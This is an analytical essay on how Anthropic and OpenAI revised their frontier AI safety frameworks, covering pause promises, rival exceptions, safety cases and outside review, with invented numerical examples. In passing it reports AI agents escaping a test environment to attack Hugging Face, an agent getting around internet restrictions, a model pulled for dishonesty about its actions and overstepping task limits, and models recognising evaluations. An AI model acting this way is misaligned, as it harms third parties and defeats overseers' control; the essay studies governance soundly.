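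Nobody knows, either, how long a leading company can delay without falling too far behind. *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* (Mathur, 2026) reports that in November 2026 Anthropic moved the start of training for its next model to January, a delay of at least six weeks. It also moved more than 100 additional employees to safety projects. Dario Amodei, the chief executive, said that no incident had prompted the decision, and he called six weeks substantial in an industry where the leading American companies are often only a few months apart. His post announcing the delay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), argues that the danger depends partly on whether developers are "willing (or required)" to hold a model back. Anthropic delayed without being required to, which supports Karnofsky's view that a company can use its discretion well. The delay also suggests that stopping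 alone for a short time is less ruinous than the argument against fixed pauses implies.

### A strong argument in place of a list

The new policy separates what Anthropic will do by itself from what it thinks the whole industry should do. At each capability threshold, it recommends that a developer make a "strong argument" that catastrophic harm will not follow. For a model that could help novices make known types of biological weapon, the developer should argue that neither use of the product nor theft of the weights will make individuals and small teams significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe. Anthropic says the argument will probably need precautions against theft and misuse protections that are hard to get around reliably. It does not prescribe particular tests or controls, saying it can't yet specify them far in advance, and it found a list of controls for future models "overly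 rigid".

Of the five parts of a criterion, this standard fixes roughly what the developer must show and leaves the test procedure and the pass mark open. Karnofsky likens the approach to drug regulation, where a company must address certain topics but has flexibility in how it makes its case.

For Anthropic itself, the standard is mostly a recommendation. The company promises to delay development and deployment in two situations, both involving models that could automate or dramatically accelerate AI research. If it has such a model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close, then for as long as it believes it has a significant lead, it must have a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. If it has strong evidence that all competitors with such models can make such arguments, it must match their overall level of protection. Otherwise its promises are more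 modest, such as keeping protections at least as strong as ASL-3. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force from July, adds that the company would "strongly consider" pausing in other cases.

Anthropic commits to publishing its reasoning in Risk Reports every three to six months. These cover its public models and any internal ones that could pose significantly greater risks from misalignment or automated research. For each threat, Anthropic describes the evidence and safeguards and assesses the remaining risk. It then gives an overall assessment and says whether the benefits justify the risks. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer approve the report. The report must have an outside review if it covers a model past the automated-research threshold and omits information that a reader would need to judge the conclusions. The Long-Term Benefit Trust,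 which appoints part of Anthropic's board, can also request one.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) for August makes an argument of this kind. Its case on misalignment consists of eight main claims, one of which is that undetected severe, pervasive misalignment is very unlikely. Four claims support this one, drawing on experience with earlier models, experiments with training designed to be adversarial, the training these models received, and tests of the models. Two of the four are only that such misalignment is "somewhat unlikely", and the other two are that it is "unlikely".

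Weaker pieces of evidence can add up to a stronger conclusion, but only if they are reasonably independent. Suppose, with invented figures, that each of the four pieces of evidence would by itself reduce the probability of hidden misalignment from one half to one quarter, dividing the odds by three. If the four are independent, together they divide the odds by 81, leaving a probability of about 1.2%. If they all share one flaw, such as models recognizing tests and behaving well in them, they count as little more than one piece of evidence, and the probability stays near 25%. Anthropic lists as a limitation that its models may recognize evaluations more often than it believes.

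An outsider can criticize each step of an argument laid out like this. According to Mowshowitz in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (2026), METR questioned the methodology of Anthropic's risk reporting but affirmed that the risk is low. The argument does not establish how unlikely a catastrophe must be for a release to be acceptable, so two people could accept every step and still disagree about releasing the model.

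Anthropic may also go ahead when it judges that the risk from the industry's models is high, partly because its own models add little to that risk. It must then describe how its models and safeguards compare with competitors', how the comparison affected its assessment, what benefits it expects, and what it has done to alert the public and encourage regulation. If the comparison plays a major role, the board and the trust must also approve the report. Anthropic promises to acknowledge when its models pose significant risk in absolute terms.

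Some invented figures show why the comparison appeals to a company and worries its critics. Suppose four companies offer equally dangerous models, and a determined attacker has an even chance of getting past each company's safeguards, independently of the others. The chance of succeeding with at least one is

1 − 0.5⁴ ≈ 94%.

If one company withdraws its model, attackers' overall chance of success falls only to 1 − 0.5³ ≈ 88%. Each of the four companies can truthfully say that its model adds about 6 percentage points, although together they account for the whole 94%. If a fixed criterion allowed attackers at most a 5% chance against any one company, and all four companies met it, the overall chance would fall to about 19%. If only one met it, the overall chance would be about 88%. Anthropic is right that a company acting alone achieves little here, but if all four reason this way, none of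 them improves its safeguards.

Anthropic still sets some targets in its Frontier Safety Roadmap, a list of public goals that it does not treat as hard commitments. In February 2026 it set a goal of building, by January 2027, an internal method that finds jailbreaks at least as well as all the outside participants in its reward programme combined. According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026), it met the goal in October, after comparing an automated system with the results of reward programmes run between April and September. This fits Karnofsky's claim that setting achievable goals gets work done. But Anthropic chose the goal and judged the result itself, and its policy did not require a delay if it missed the goal.

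### Piper Alpha and the offshore precedent

Safety engineering has a precedent for asking operators to argue their case. In July 1988, explosions and fire destroyed Piper Alpha, an oil platform in the British North Sea, killing 167 people. After a public inquiry led by the judge Lord Cullen, British offshore regulation moved from prescriptive rules to goals, and each operator had to argue in a safety case that its installation met them. An operator can install every item on a list and still overlook how a fire would spread on its own platform. Writing a safety case makes the operator work through that platform's hazards, and the operator can use better protection than was known when the list was written.

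Frontier models change quickly and differ from one another, so the case for goals carries over fairly well. But an offshore operator has to convince a regulator, HSE, before it can operate, whereas at Anthropic the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer decide whether the company's own argument is good enough. Anthropic accepts that this is second best, and writes that third parties should ideally determine which developers have to make such arguments and which arguments are adequate. The Cullen reforms therefore support Anthropic's recommendation for the industry much better than they support its present policy. Comparison with rivals also has no obvious offshore equivalent, since an operator could hardly defend a dangerous platform by saying that a neighbour's is dangerous too.

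### Honesty and trust

Williams and Freund changed their minds about the new policy as they studied it. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* (2026), written for the AI governance research organisation GovAI, they say they first reacted negatively, mainly because Anthropic had dropped its promise to pause. They still think this makes Anthropic more likely to deploy a model with unacceptable risks. Breaking the promise would have drawn intense public scrutiny, and they doubt that a report admitting high risk would do the same. They also worry that other companies will weaken their commitments without adding comparable transparency, and that Anthropic will mostly assess its own work.

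They were persuaded partly by the new information. They know of no other frontier developer that explains its decisions to proceed in a structured way, and the reports cover some internal models. Anthropic has also kept its existing safeguards. Their main argument, though, compares three options for the company. It could keep the promise, pause and fall behind. It could keep the promise but invoke the escape clause, which would tempt it to understate its marginal risk. Or it could drop the promise, explain why, and add other measures. They prefer the third because they think honesty about constraints is better than commitments a company won't follow.

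Mowshowitz agrees that Anthropic was right to admit in advance that it would not keep the old promise, but he objects to how much discretion the new policy gives the company. Anthropic promises a good argument, he writes, but "They decide what is a good argument." Any company that wants a release badly enough can produce an argument that convinces itself, and he finds no gate that a model must pass before release. (The Responsible Scaling Officer still approves relevant deployments, but that is also an internal judgment.) This requires outsiders to trust Anthropic's leaders, and he thinks the way the company dropped its earlier commitments gives outsiders less reason to do so. He quotes Oliver Habryka, a prominent critic, who says Anthropic employees told him more than a dozen times that the old policy was binding.

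Drake Thomas, an Anthropic employee whose reply Mowshowitz also quotes, concedes that he and others made the commitments sound much firmer than they were, and that this was poor judgment. He still prefers the new policy because outsiders can now ask whether Anthropic's measures are any good, whereas the earlier debate was mostly about whether it was following the text of its policy. Mowshowitz's objection also applies to the old policy, since Anthropic could always rewrite it. Mowshowitz himself thinks that when Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6, shortly before the change, it had mostly been relying on arguments it found reasonable. He has promised to say publicly that he was wrong if Anthropic makes an extended and costly pause. Whether the six-week delay counts as one is debatable.

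The appeal to honesty is also incomplete, because it relies on Anthropic's own forecast that it would not keep its promise, which it had the power to keep. Even if the forecast is right, it justifies dropping only the promises that the company could not keep. Williams and Freund name less demanding ones it could have made, such as a minimum number of staff for its Roadmap goals, or the board's approval before it deploys any model above a certain capability.

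## The argument for fixing the procedure and leaving the verdict open

A company that will not promise to stop can still commit in advance to how it will decide. Before testing a model, it can fix the questions it must answer, the test plan, the reviewers and its duty to publish reasons, and leave the verdict open until it has the evidence. It also commits to treating the model as unsafe until the developer has shown otherwise, and sets a few minimum conditions. Failing any of these rules out release, however good the other evidence is, and reviewers may still reject a model that meets them all.

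A company whose model might help with cyberattacks could commit in writing to have two outside teams each spend four weeks attacking the safeguards, and to withhold the model if either team finds a method that works on every request. Reviewers would judge lesser failures by what an attacker could gain from each, so the company would not set an acceptable number in advance. This fixes the test procedure, but it fixes a pass mark and a consequence only for the worst result. The European Union's Code of Practice is similar in that it requires risk tiers but lets developers decide where to set them.

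### Claims, arguments and evidence

The usual tool for this approach is the safety case, which British offshore operators have to write. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) was one of the first proposals to apply the method to frontier models. It divides a safety case into objectives, arguments, evidence and scope. The objectives define what "safe enough" means. The arguments break that down into smaller claims and explain why the evidence supports them. The scope states the conditions under which the case holds, such as who can use the model and with which safeguards. The developer writes the case, someone else reviews it, and a decision-maker such as a board or a regulator gives the verdict.

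Buhl and colleagues add that a developer must show that it followed its own framework and explain why following it keeps the risk acceptable. If the developer argues that a model falls below a capability threshold, for example, it must also defend the threshold. They also see safety cases as a way to use broad standards such as "the safeguards are sufficient", because detailed commitments may not suit future models that nobody yet understands well.

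The sample case from Buhl and colleagues concerns an assistant open to anyone with a free account. It counts the risk as unacceptable if the model's yearly probability of causing an event with at least 1,000 deaths is 1 in 10 million or more. The developer argues that the model couldn't cause such harm even if it tried, and allows a margin for a year of better prompting and tools and for some further training. Once improvements exceed the margin, the developer must write a new case. Buhl and colleagues offer this as an illustration and do not claim that it would be sufficient. By the rule used for the safety valve, confirming directly that the model meets the objective would take about 30 million years of operation without such an event, so the conclusion depends mostly on the argument.

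In a hypothetical example, a developer concedes that its model, without safeguards, could help a novice make a known biological weapon. Before testing, the developer sets the objective that at most 1% of novices who try will get this help. The scope is six months of public access through the company's own servers.

| Claim | Argument | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| At most 5% of novices get past the filters | The testers were more skilled than the novices and had as much time | None of 60 testers got useful help in two weeks |
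| Staff ban about 90% of those who get past, before they have learned enough | The simulated offenders behaved as real ones would | Staff banned 54 of 60 simulated offenders in time |
| Nobody can remove the filters | That would take the weights, which stay on secured servers | An outside team failed to reach the weights |

If the filters and the staff fail independently, at most about 0.05 × 0.10 = 0.5% of novices get the help, which is within the limit. A critic could accept every item in the last column and still reject this conclusion, because someone who gets past the filters by disguising requests as coursework may fool the staff with the same disguise. If everyone who beats the filters also beats the staff, up to 5% get through, five times the limit. The developer then has to run another test, in which the simulated offenders use the best disguises the testers can devise. Under this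 procedure, the critic can object to a specific assumption and the developer must respond, but someone must still judge whether the new test is realistic enough.

### What the AI proposals lost

Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), safety assurance specialists at the University of York, argue in *Clear, Compelling Arguments* that AI researchers borrowed the term and the basic idea of a safety case but left out much of the method.

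Feakins and colleagues object mainly to timing. Safety engineers begin a safety case when development starts and maintain it until they retire the system. Clymer and colleagues, who made another early proposal for AI, concentrated on the decision to deploy, in which the developer tests a finished model, finds no serious problem and concludes that it is safe. Feakins and colleagues reply that an aircraft engine is safe because of decisions engineers made throughout its design, and that testing it against bird strikes is only one step. For an AI model, the earlier decisions include whether to change the training methods to limit knowledge about weapons, and whether to use a design that performs better but hides more of its reasoning. They acknowledge that Buhl and colleagues briefly discuss the rest of the life cycle.

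Some AI proposals also omit the argument that connects a claim to its evidence. Feakins and colleagues cite a published template in which the claim that a system poses no risk of novel cyberattacks rests directly on evidence. Deleting the middle column of the invented fragment would have the same effect. The test results would still look reassuring, but a reader could not see that the second claim depends on simulated offenders behaving like real ones.

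Safety engineers also base a safety case on hazard analysis. Without that analysis, the case can become what engineers call "paper safety", a document that merely approves a decision already made. The standard cautionary example is the safety case for the Royal Air Force's Nimrod aircraft. AI developers have reason to worry about paper safety, since Ziosi and colleagues found that most organisations do not systematically list the ways people could misuse their systems.

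The AI safety researcher Greenblatt raises a related objection, that safety cases have bad "epistemic effects", meaning they make people reason worse. He thinks developers should concentrate on gathering evidence. Feakins and colleagues answer that a proper safety case gathers evidence about risk throughout development. This answers only part of the objection, because engineers whose job is to argue that a system is safe may look for supporting evidence at every stage. Assigning somebody else to argue the opposite seems a more direct remedy.

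Feakins and colleagues also point out that the early proposals justified safety cases by their use in other industries. If AI developers drop the features that other industries rely on, that record no longer supports safety cases for AI. There is also little empirical evidence that safety cases work, as Buhl and colleagues concede, although practitioners mostly consider them effective. The better reason to write one is to expose its assumptions to people who may disagree with them.

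### OpenAI's guidelines for training

OpenAI has since applied the idea to an earlier stage, training. In July 2026 its agents broke out of a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and in September another agent got around its internet restrictions. On 28 September OpenAI wrote in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that developers should now have to document their safety reasoning in a structured form before proceeding with any reinforcement learning run on a frontier model, in which the model earns rewards for completing tasks. OpenAI called full safety cases "an aspirational north star" because each new level of capability brings complexity that makes the rigour of aviation or nuclear power hard to match.

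According to Bu Shuqing's article *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, on the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn, OpenAI's guidelines require a written safety case covering how the company trains the model to behave as intended, contains it and monitors it. Another staff member then writes a dissent, looking for flaws in the argument and independently estimating the risk, and the training team has to respond. The senior reviewers include a research head or vice-president, the head of safety and the chief scientist, and any one of them can veto the run. The run's leader is accountable for the safety case in performance reviews. Auditors get enough access to check the safety case, and if a new problem might invalidate it, the company must start its plan for pausing all affected runs.

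OpenAI also set some minimum conditions. If nobody acknowledges a priority alert in time, the run pauses automatically. According to *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* in The Indian Express, developers should also track whether models recognise that they are being tested, and set thresholds that block further progress. Otherwise the verdict is open, and Bu describes who may refuse a run but no level of risk at which they must do so. The duty to publish that Bu describes covers the findings of investigations into serious incidents, so the company could keep the safety case for an uneventful run private.

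The guidelines cover only reinforcement learning and leave out internal and external deployment, as The Indian Express noted. In a sense this reverses the gap that Feakins and colleagues found in the academic proposals. In November OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) extended the approach. The company said it had introduced safety cases, and that a model needs one safety review to move from research to staff use and another before it goes to outside customers. The wording on who checks these decisions is looser, since determinations "may be reviewed" with its Safety Advisory Group. Under the 2025 framework that group only makes recommendations and management decides, as The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities* explained.

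Mowshowitz, in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, called the guidelines a good list and far better than current practice. He doubted that following every item would amount to a safety case for a sufficiently advanced system, and he worried about the habit of listing dangers. Feakins and colleagues would probably agree, because a list of safeguards does not explain why they are enough. Mowshowitz would also give vetoes to the board and to technical staff, so that one level of management doesn't hold them all.

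The same day, it was reported that OpenAI had cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model had done worse than its predecessor on honesty about its own actions and on staying within the limits of its task. The cancellation shows that a company can decide against a release by judgment. It does not show how OpenAI would decide if safety and sales conflicted, because Sam Altman, the chief executive, said the model would not have been good for users.

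### A rule, a panel and both

Whether open judgment improves on a fixed test depends on who does the judging. In an invented example, developers want to release 100 models, 10 of which are unsafe. Releasing an unsafe model causes 20 units of harm, and blocking a safe one causes 1. A fixed test misses 3 unsafe models and blocks 9 safe ones, so the total harm is 3 × 20 + 9 × 1 = 69 units. The other rows are calculated the same way.

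| Who decides | Unsafe models released | Safe models blocked | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed test | 3 | 9 | 69 |
| Unbiased panel | 1 | 4 | 24 |
| Panel biased toward release | 5 | 1 | 101 |
| Test and biased panel, independent errors | 1.5 | 9.9 | 39.9 |
| Test and biased panel, fully overlapping errors | 3 | 9 | 69 |

The unbiased panel makes fewer errors of both kinds than the test, so a company that could be sure its panel was unbiased would not want the test to decide. The biased panel is worse than the test, and even worse than blocking all 100 models, which would give a total loss of 90. It would beat the test only if releasing an unsafe model were less than four times as bad as blocking a safe one.

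In the last two rows, a model must pass both the test and the biased panel. If their errors are independent, both miss 10 × 0.3 × 0.5 = 1.5 unsafe models, and the cost falls to 39.9 even though a few more safe models fail. If the errors fully overlap, the panel approves every unsafe model that the test missed, so it adds nothing and the cost is 69 again. This could happen if the panel mostly reads the test results and has no other evidence.

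Since companies can't know in advance whether their panel is biased, the relevant comparison is between the panel alone and the panel with the test as a minimum condition. If the panel's errors and the test's are independent, adding the test helps either panel, lowering the unbiased panel's cost from 24 to 18.6. If they overlap fully, adding the test raises the unbiased panel's cost to 29 because more safe models fail, but it lowers the biased panel's cost from 101 to 69. In that case, the test is worth adding if the chance that the panel is biased exceeds about 14%. Few outsiders would put the chance below that for a panel of the developer's own executives.

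The same losses justify the burden of proof. A panel should release a model only if the expected harm from releasing it is smaller than the expected loss from blocking it. If p is the probability that the model is unsafe, that means 20p < 1 − p, or p below 1 in 21. "Probably safe" is therefore far too low a standard. With no evidence, p is 1 in 10 in this example, so the panel should refuse.

Vetoes like those in OpenAI's guidelines can also correct for bias. If three reviewers are each as biased as the panel in the table and their errors are independent, all three approve an unsafe model one time in eight, and the total cost is about 28, close to that of the unbiased panel. If they make the same errors, the cost stays at 101. For three executives who read the same safety case and face the same launch date, the cost will probably be closer to 101.

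### Whether the verdict can absorb the procedure

Critics can object that even a carefully fixed procedure doesn't constrain a company that leaves the verdict open. Staff can run every planned test, someone can write the dissent, the team can answer it, and the executives can still approve the release they wanted from the start. The company can then cite the procedure as proof of its care. David Robinson, who led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, argued more broadly when he resigned in 2026 that rules and laws matter less than culture. Mowshowitz quotes his statement in *The Safety Culture at the Labs is Broken*.

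OpenAI's record gives the objection some force. Months before the attack on Hugging Face, two employees warned top executives that the company was not monitoring its newest models properly during testing. According to DT Next's *OpenAI Ignored Employees Who Warned It Wasn't Doing Enough About Security*, which carried reporting by The New York Times, the executives answered that testing had to move as fast as possible so the company could release the models on time. A rule requiring a written dissent would have put that answer on record but would not have forced the executives to change it.

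Defenders of the middle position can reply that the minimum conditions do not depend on the verdict. In the example, requiring the test as well as the biased panel keeps the loss to at most 70, whatever the overlap, compared with 101 for the panel alone. Fixing the test plan also stops a company from choosing its evidence after seeing the results. A procedure also creates a record, which lets outsiders check whether anyone dissented and whether the company answered, even if they cannot tell whether the verdict was right. This reply fails if the company may waive the minimum conditions or if nobody outside sees the record, and OpenAI's promises are weakest on publication.

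Outside assessors could supply some of the independence that a company's own reviewers lack. On 16 November OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations, including METR and Apollo Research, whose work it described as "complementing our safety cases". Apollo will test four claims that could come straight from a safety case:

- training did not reward models for working against their developers;
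- strong tests do not bring out such behaviour;
- models have not attempted it during internal use;
- monitors could detect the reasoning behind it.

Apollo has access to unreleased models and training data, so it can gather evidence that the executives don't already have. Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the choice of assessors but found that the arrangement fell short of the employee-level access Altman had promised. OpenAI may ask Apollo to redact confidential information, but it may not ask for redactions merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo needs the company's formal confirmation before it publishes anything it learned only from talking to staff, and it may tell readers if OpenAI refuses. Mint's *The Signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs* reported that, according to METR, OpenAI had redacted some of METR's findings in an earlier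 pilot.

The same article describes how OpenAI fired three outspoken safety researchers. The company says it fired them for breaking its rules on sensitive information, not for raising concerns. The three dispute this. Whoever is right, employees who saw this happen may write a milder dissent than an outsider would.

OpenAI's leaders have since proposed something similar for the whole industry. According to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, want common limits on capability, and they want each developer to show that it has adequate safeguards before a model crosses one. The limits would be fixed, though adjustable as safety techniques improve, and deciding which safeguards are adequate would still partly require judgment. Altman and Brockman suggest focusing the first limit on whether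 people can still monitor how the model works. They leave open who would enforce the limits.

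## What changed when the frameworks were revised

Developers wrote most of the limits on their own releases, and they can rewrite them. Anthropic had published at least nine versions of its policy by July 2026. OpenAI has published two versions of its framework and announced another revision. A developer may revise a framework because it has learned something about the danger or its tests, or because the old text has become too burdensome to follow. It will probably call the change an improvement either way, so outsiders have to compare the texts themselves. The clauses most worth tracking are the promise to pause, the exception for rivals' conduct and the threshold for automated AI research.

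### Anthropic gives up its fixed tests

The first version of Anthropic's policy, from September 2023, set out its evaluations in advance, including some of the numbers. Anthropic had to test its models every three months and spend 1% of compute on elicitation, or drawing out a model's full abilities. The tests also had to give warning while a model was still a sixfold increase in scale away from being dangerous.

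Version 2.0, from October 2024, dropped these figures and instead required Anthropic to make an affirmative case that a model was far enough below each threshold, using whatever tests it thought best. According to the change log in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), predefined tests could miss new dangers or be too strict, and the best tests changed too often for the board to approve them beforehand. Anthropic also said that testing every three months had pushed staff to test often rather than well. The new interval was six months, or less if a model's effective compute, which combines computing power with better algorithms, had grown fourfold.

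When it released version 2.0, Anthropic listed four places where it had not fully followed the old text. It had finished one round of tests three days late, and it doubled the interval between rounds. It had replaced its tests of autonomy without updating the policy, which the old wording arguably required, and it clarified the wording. In one area its tests were not designed to establish the sixfold buffer, and it dropped the buffer. It had also left out basic elicitation techniques, such as letting the model reason step by step, and only this lapse led to better tracking without a rule change. Anthropic judged that the lapses had posed minimal risk and concluded that it needed more flexibility and better records of its compliance. Publishing the list was candid, and three days is a trivial delay, but a company that relaxes the requirements it misses will eventually have only requirements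 it can always meet.

Version 2.0 gave Anthropic more freedom to choose its tests, but it also required the company to treat a model as having crossed a threshold unless it could show that the model was below it. Anthropic therefore activated its ASL-3 protections in May 2025 without compelling evidence that the risk was high. Under a fixed test, a model that scored just below the pass mark could have been released with the old safeguards.

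Anthropic also stopped listing the safeguards it would use and instead described what they had to achieve. For example, red-teaming had to show that realistic attackers were "highly unlikely to be able to consistently elicit" information that would greatly help them cause a catastrophe. In a footnote, Anthropic left open how long the red team should try, what access it should have and what result would count as a pass. It argued that a sensible pass mark depends on how well the company monitors its users and how fast it can respond to jailbreaks. This is reasonable, but it leaves the company to set the pass mark when it already has a model ready to release.

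### Insiders and the security standard

Version 2.2 took effect on 14 May 2025, and Anthropic called it a minor revision. It changed one footnote about who the ASL-3 Security Standard had to keep away from the model weights. The earlier text did not require protection against "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders". The new one extended that exemption to all sophisticated insiders, meaning anyone who has lasting access to the systems that process the weights or can request temporary access. This made the standard easier to meet. Every Anthropic model was still under the weaker ASL-2 standard at that point, but Anthropic activated ASL-3 for a model before the end of the month.

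Anthropic explained that it was worried about large numbers of people using an unguarded model to make weapons, and thought a universal jailbreak, one that works on almost any request, was more likely to lead to that than theft. Only a few employees could steal the weights, so excluding them made little difference to the risk. For models that automate AI research, Anthropic feared sabotage by the models more than theft of them.

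The argument about weapons is incomplete because a single thief could give everyone an unguarded model by posting the weights online. The small number of potential thieves is therefore reassuring only if each of them is very unlikely to do this. Anthropic could also have made the same argument seven months earlier, when version 2.0 set out which attackers the standard covered. The timing may still have an innocent explanation. Karnofsky has described staff disagreeing about whether the requirement covered such insiders, and they may have realized they had to settle the question only when the deadline made them read the rule closely.

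### The exception for rivals

Until version 3.0, Anthropic's policy let the company relax its rules because of what other developers did. In 2023 the company could do so only in an "extreme emergency". Williams and Freund quote the policy's example, in which "a clearly bad actor" scales up so recklessly that it will probably cause an imminent global catastrophe unless stopped, and AI would help stop it.

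Version 2.0 dropped the requirements that the other developer be a bad actor and that catastrophe be imminent. The exception let Anthropic lower its own safeguards if another developer had passed a Capability Threshold, or was "on track to imminently pass" one, without equivalent safeguards and so posed a serious risk to the world. The rationale was that Anthropic would be adding little to the risk, a justification that applies far more often than the original one of self-defence. In return, Anthropic promised to acknowledge the overall level of risk and to invest significantly in persuading the US government to regulate. METR's escape clause had put such efforts first, whereas Anthropic could lower its safeguards before making its case to the government.

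The clause was in a footnote to the sentence about how Anthropic amends its policy. The change log for version 2.0 describes the eleven changes that Anthropic considered most notable, but it leaves out the wider exception, one of the most consequential changes in the document.

OpenAI's April 2025 framework has a similar clause. According to the headline of *OpenAI says it may adjust its safety requirements* (2025), a news report from that month, the company may do so if a rival lab releases high-risk AI. On that wording, the rival must already have released its model. Outsiders can check that more easily than whether a rival is about to pass a threshold.

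Clauses like Anthropic's can also trigger each other. If two developers both have one, and each believes the other is about to pass a threshold without adequate safeguards, each may lower its own safeguards and so make the other's belief true. Developers know little about each other's unreleased models, so a mistaken belief could be enough to start this.

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy reversed the default. Williams and Freund point out that the company used to start from a high level of protection, which it could lower if competitors did not match it. It now starts from a lower level and adds more protection if competitors do, or if it has a clear lead. It now also promises a significant effort to match a competitor's safeguards if it has strong evidence that they work better and the costs are comparable.

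### The threshold for automated AI research

The 2023 policy had no threshold for AI research. It did have one for autonomous replication and adaptation, roughly a model's ability to keep itself running and spread without human help, which would have triggered stronger safeguards automatically. In version 2.0, Anthropic reduced this threshold to a checkpoint at which it would test further and speed up its preparations. The company explained that it had wanted some threshold in place while it worked out what the threats were, and that it no longer thought these abilities required ASL-3 safeguards.

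Version 2.0 also introduced a threshold for models that can significantly advance AI development, and version 2.1 split it in two in March 2025. AI R&D-4 was the ability to fully automate the work of an entry-level remote researcher at Anthropic. At that level, Anthropic had to have ASL-3 security in place and make an affirmative case that it had reduced the risks from misaligned models to acceptable levels. AI R&D-5 was the ability to dramatically accelerate AI progress, and it required at least ASL-4 security, which is meant to stop state-backed thieves.

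On 10 February 2026 Anthropic announced that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed AI R&D-4, but said this was becoming harder to rule out. Version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy took effect two weeks later and removed AI R&D-4. The only remaining AI R&D threshold was the ability to "compress two years of 2018–2024 AI progress into a single year", which had been Anthropic's working definition of AI R&D-5.

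The new threshold is far higher, as Anthropic's own figures show. In version 2.2 it estimated that effective compute grew about 35-fold a year between 2018 and 2024. It got this figure by multiplying 4.2 for computing power, 2.8 for better algorithms and 3 for improvements made after the main training run, the last being an informal estimate. Two such years in one would mean growth of 35², which Anthropic rounds to 1,000. Now suppose that AI doubled the pace of both kinds of research progress while computing power went on growing at its usual rate, since chips and data centres still take time to build. The growth in one year would be

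4.2 × 2.8² × 3² ≈ 296.

This is less than a third of the threshold, even though all the research would be moving twice as fast. Research would have to move about 2.6 times as fast to reach 1,000. In April, Anthropic confirmed in version 3.1 that it meant a doubling in the rate of progress in AI capabilities, not in researchers' productivity.

When Anthropic removed the AI R&D-4 threshold, it also dropped the attached commitment to make an affirmative case about misalignment. It recommends that the whole industry make a "strong argument", and its Risk Reports may cover some of the same material. Anthropic had already done part of this voluntarily. When it launched Claude Opus 4.5, it promised a sabotage risk report for every later frontier model clearly more capable than Opus 4.5, and it published the report on Opus 4.6 the same day it announced that the model was below the threshold. Version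 3.0 also added a risk category for high-stakes sabotage, in which a model with wide access could manipulate the training or deployment of its successors.

### The promise to pause

Anthropic described version 2.2 as a public commitment not to train or deploy models that could cause catastrophic harm unless its safeguards kept the risk below acceptable levels. The rules put several steps before a pause. If a model needed ASL-3 safeguards that were not ready, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer could approve interim measures that gave the same assurance, such as blocking certain responses. If those were not enough, Anthropic would replace the deployed model with a weaker one. If the model's weights weren't secure, it would delete them. It would also stop training any equally or more capable model until it met the security standard. Anthropic wrote that it should rarely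 need the stronger restrictions.

The exception for rivals could apply to every safeguard, so none was unconditional. People still disagree about how strong the promise was. Williams and Freund thought even before the rewrite that Anthropic was unlikely to pause, but they also say the company gave the impression of being bound and did not correct that impression.

Version 3.0 removed the general commitment to delay. Anthropic now promises to delay only in two narrow situations involving models that could automate AI research. Williams and Freund say it is unclear whether Anthropic would pause even if it couldn't meet the modest commitments it still makes regardless of what competitors do. In version 3.1, Anthropic stated that it can pause whenever it thinks fit, which creates no obligation. In version 3.4, it says it would "strongly consider" pausing in some further cases.

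Protection against state-backed thieves also changed from a requirement to a recommendation for the industry. In version 2.2, Anthropic had written that its required safeguards were "achievable with sufficient investment and advance planning". Nine months later, Karnofsky wrote in explaining the rewrite that he saw no way to meet the next security requirement in time without a pause or something close to one. Either the earlier statement was too optimistic or Anthropic had not made the investment, and it is unclear which from the reasons Anthropic published.

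The 2026 rewrite also shortened the list of dangers. Anthropic removed radiological and nuclear weapons and the references to cyber operations. Cyber operations had never had a threshold, but in version 2.2 Anthropic had committed to keep assessing them. Anthropic did not explain the removals, and Williams and Freund guess that it no longer expected catastrophes from these sources. Six months later, OpenAI declared one of its own models critically dangerous in cyber operations.

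Anthropic's later changes have been small. Version 3.2, from the end of April 2026, lets the Long-Term Benefit Trust request outside reviews of Risk Reports and approve the company's choice of reviewers. In version 3.3, from May, Anthropic revised its threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons "to better track the threat model of concern". It is unclear from this wording whether the threshold went up or down, but readers can check the marked-up comparison. Anthropic publishes these comparisons for versions 2.2, 3.1, 3.2 and 3.3. Its version list shows none for 2.0 or 3.0, the two rewrites that changed the most.

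### OpenAI's two texts and its announced revision

*OpenAI Preparedness Framework (Beta)*, an entry in the AGORA database of AI policies, dates OpenAI's first framework to 18 December 2023. The framework rated models Low, Medium, High or Critical and set separate thresholds for deployment and further training. *On OpenAI's Preparedness Framework*, an early analysis, welcomed this separation. Mowshowitz later wrote that, at Critical, OpenAI was to stop training and ideally return to an earlier version of the model.

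The April 2025 revision kept only High and Critical. Low and Medium had little effect on releases, because every capable model was at least Medium and OpenAI could release Medium models. Mowshowitz still regretted losing them because they helped people compare models on a scale. The change at Critical mattered more. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* now required safeguards during development "irrespective of deployment plans", where it had previously required a halt. Another critique, *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, noted that OpenAI had not yet specified those safeguards. OpenAI made this change ten months before Anthropic dropped its own general commitment to pause.

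OpenAI also narrowed the kinds of danger its framework covers. In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, Mowshowitz objected to the requirement that a risk be plausible, measurable, severe, net new, and either instantaneous or irremediable. "Net new" makes marginal risk part of the definition, and "measurable" excludes dangers that nobody can yet test for.

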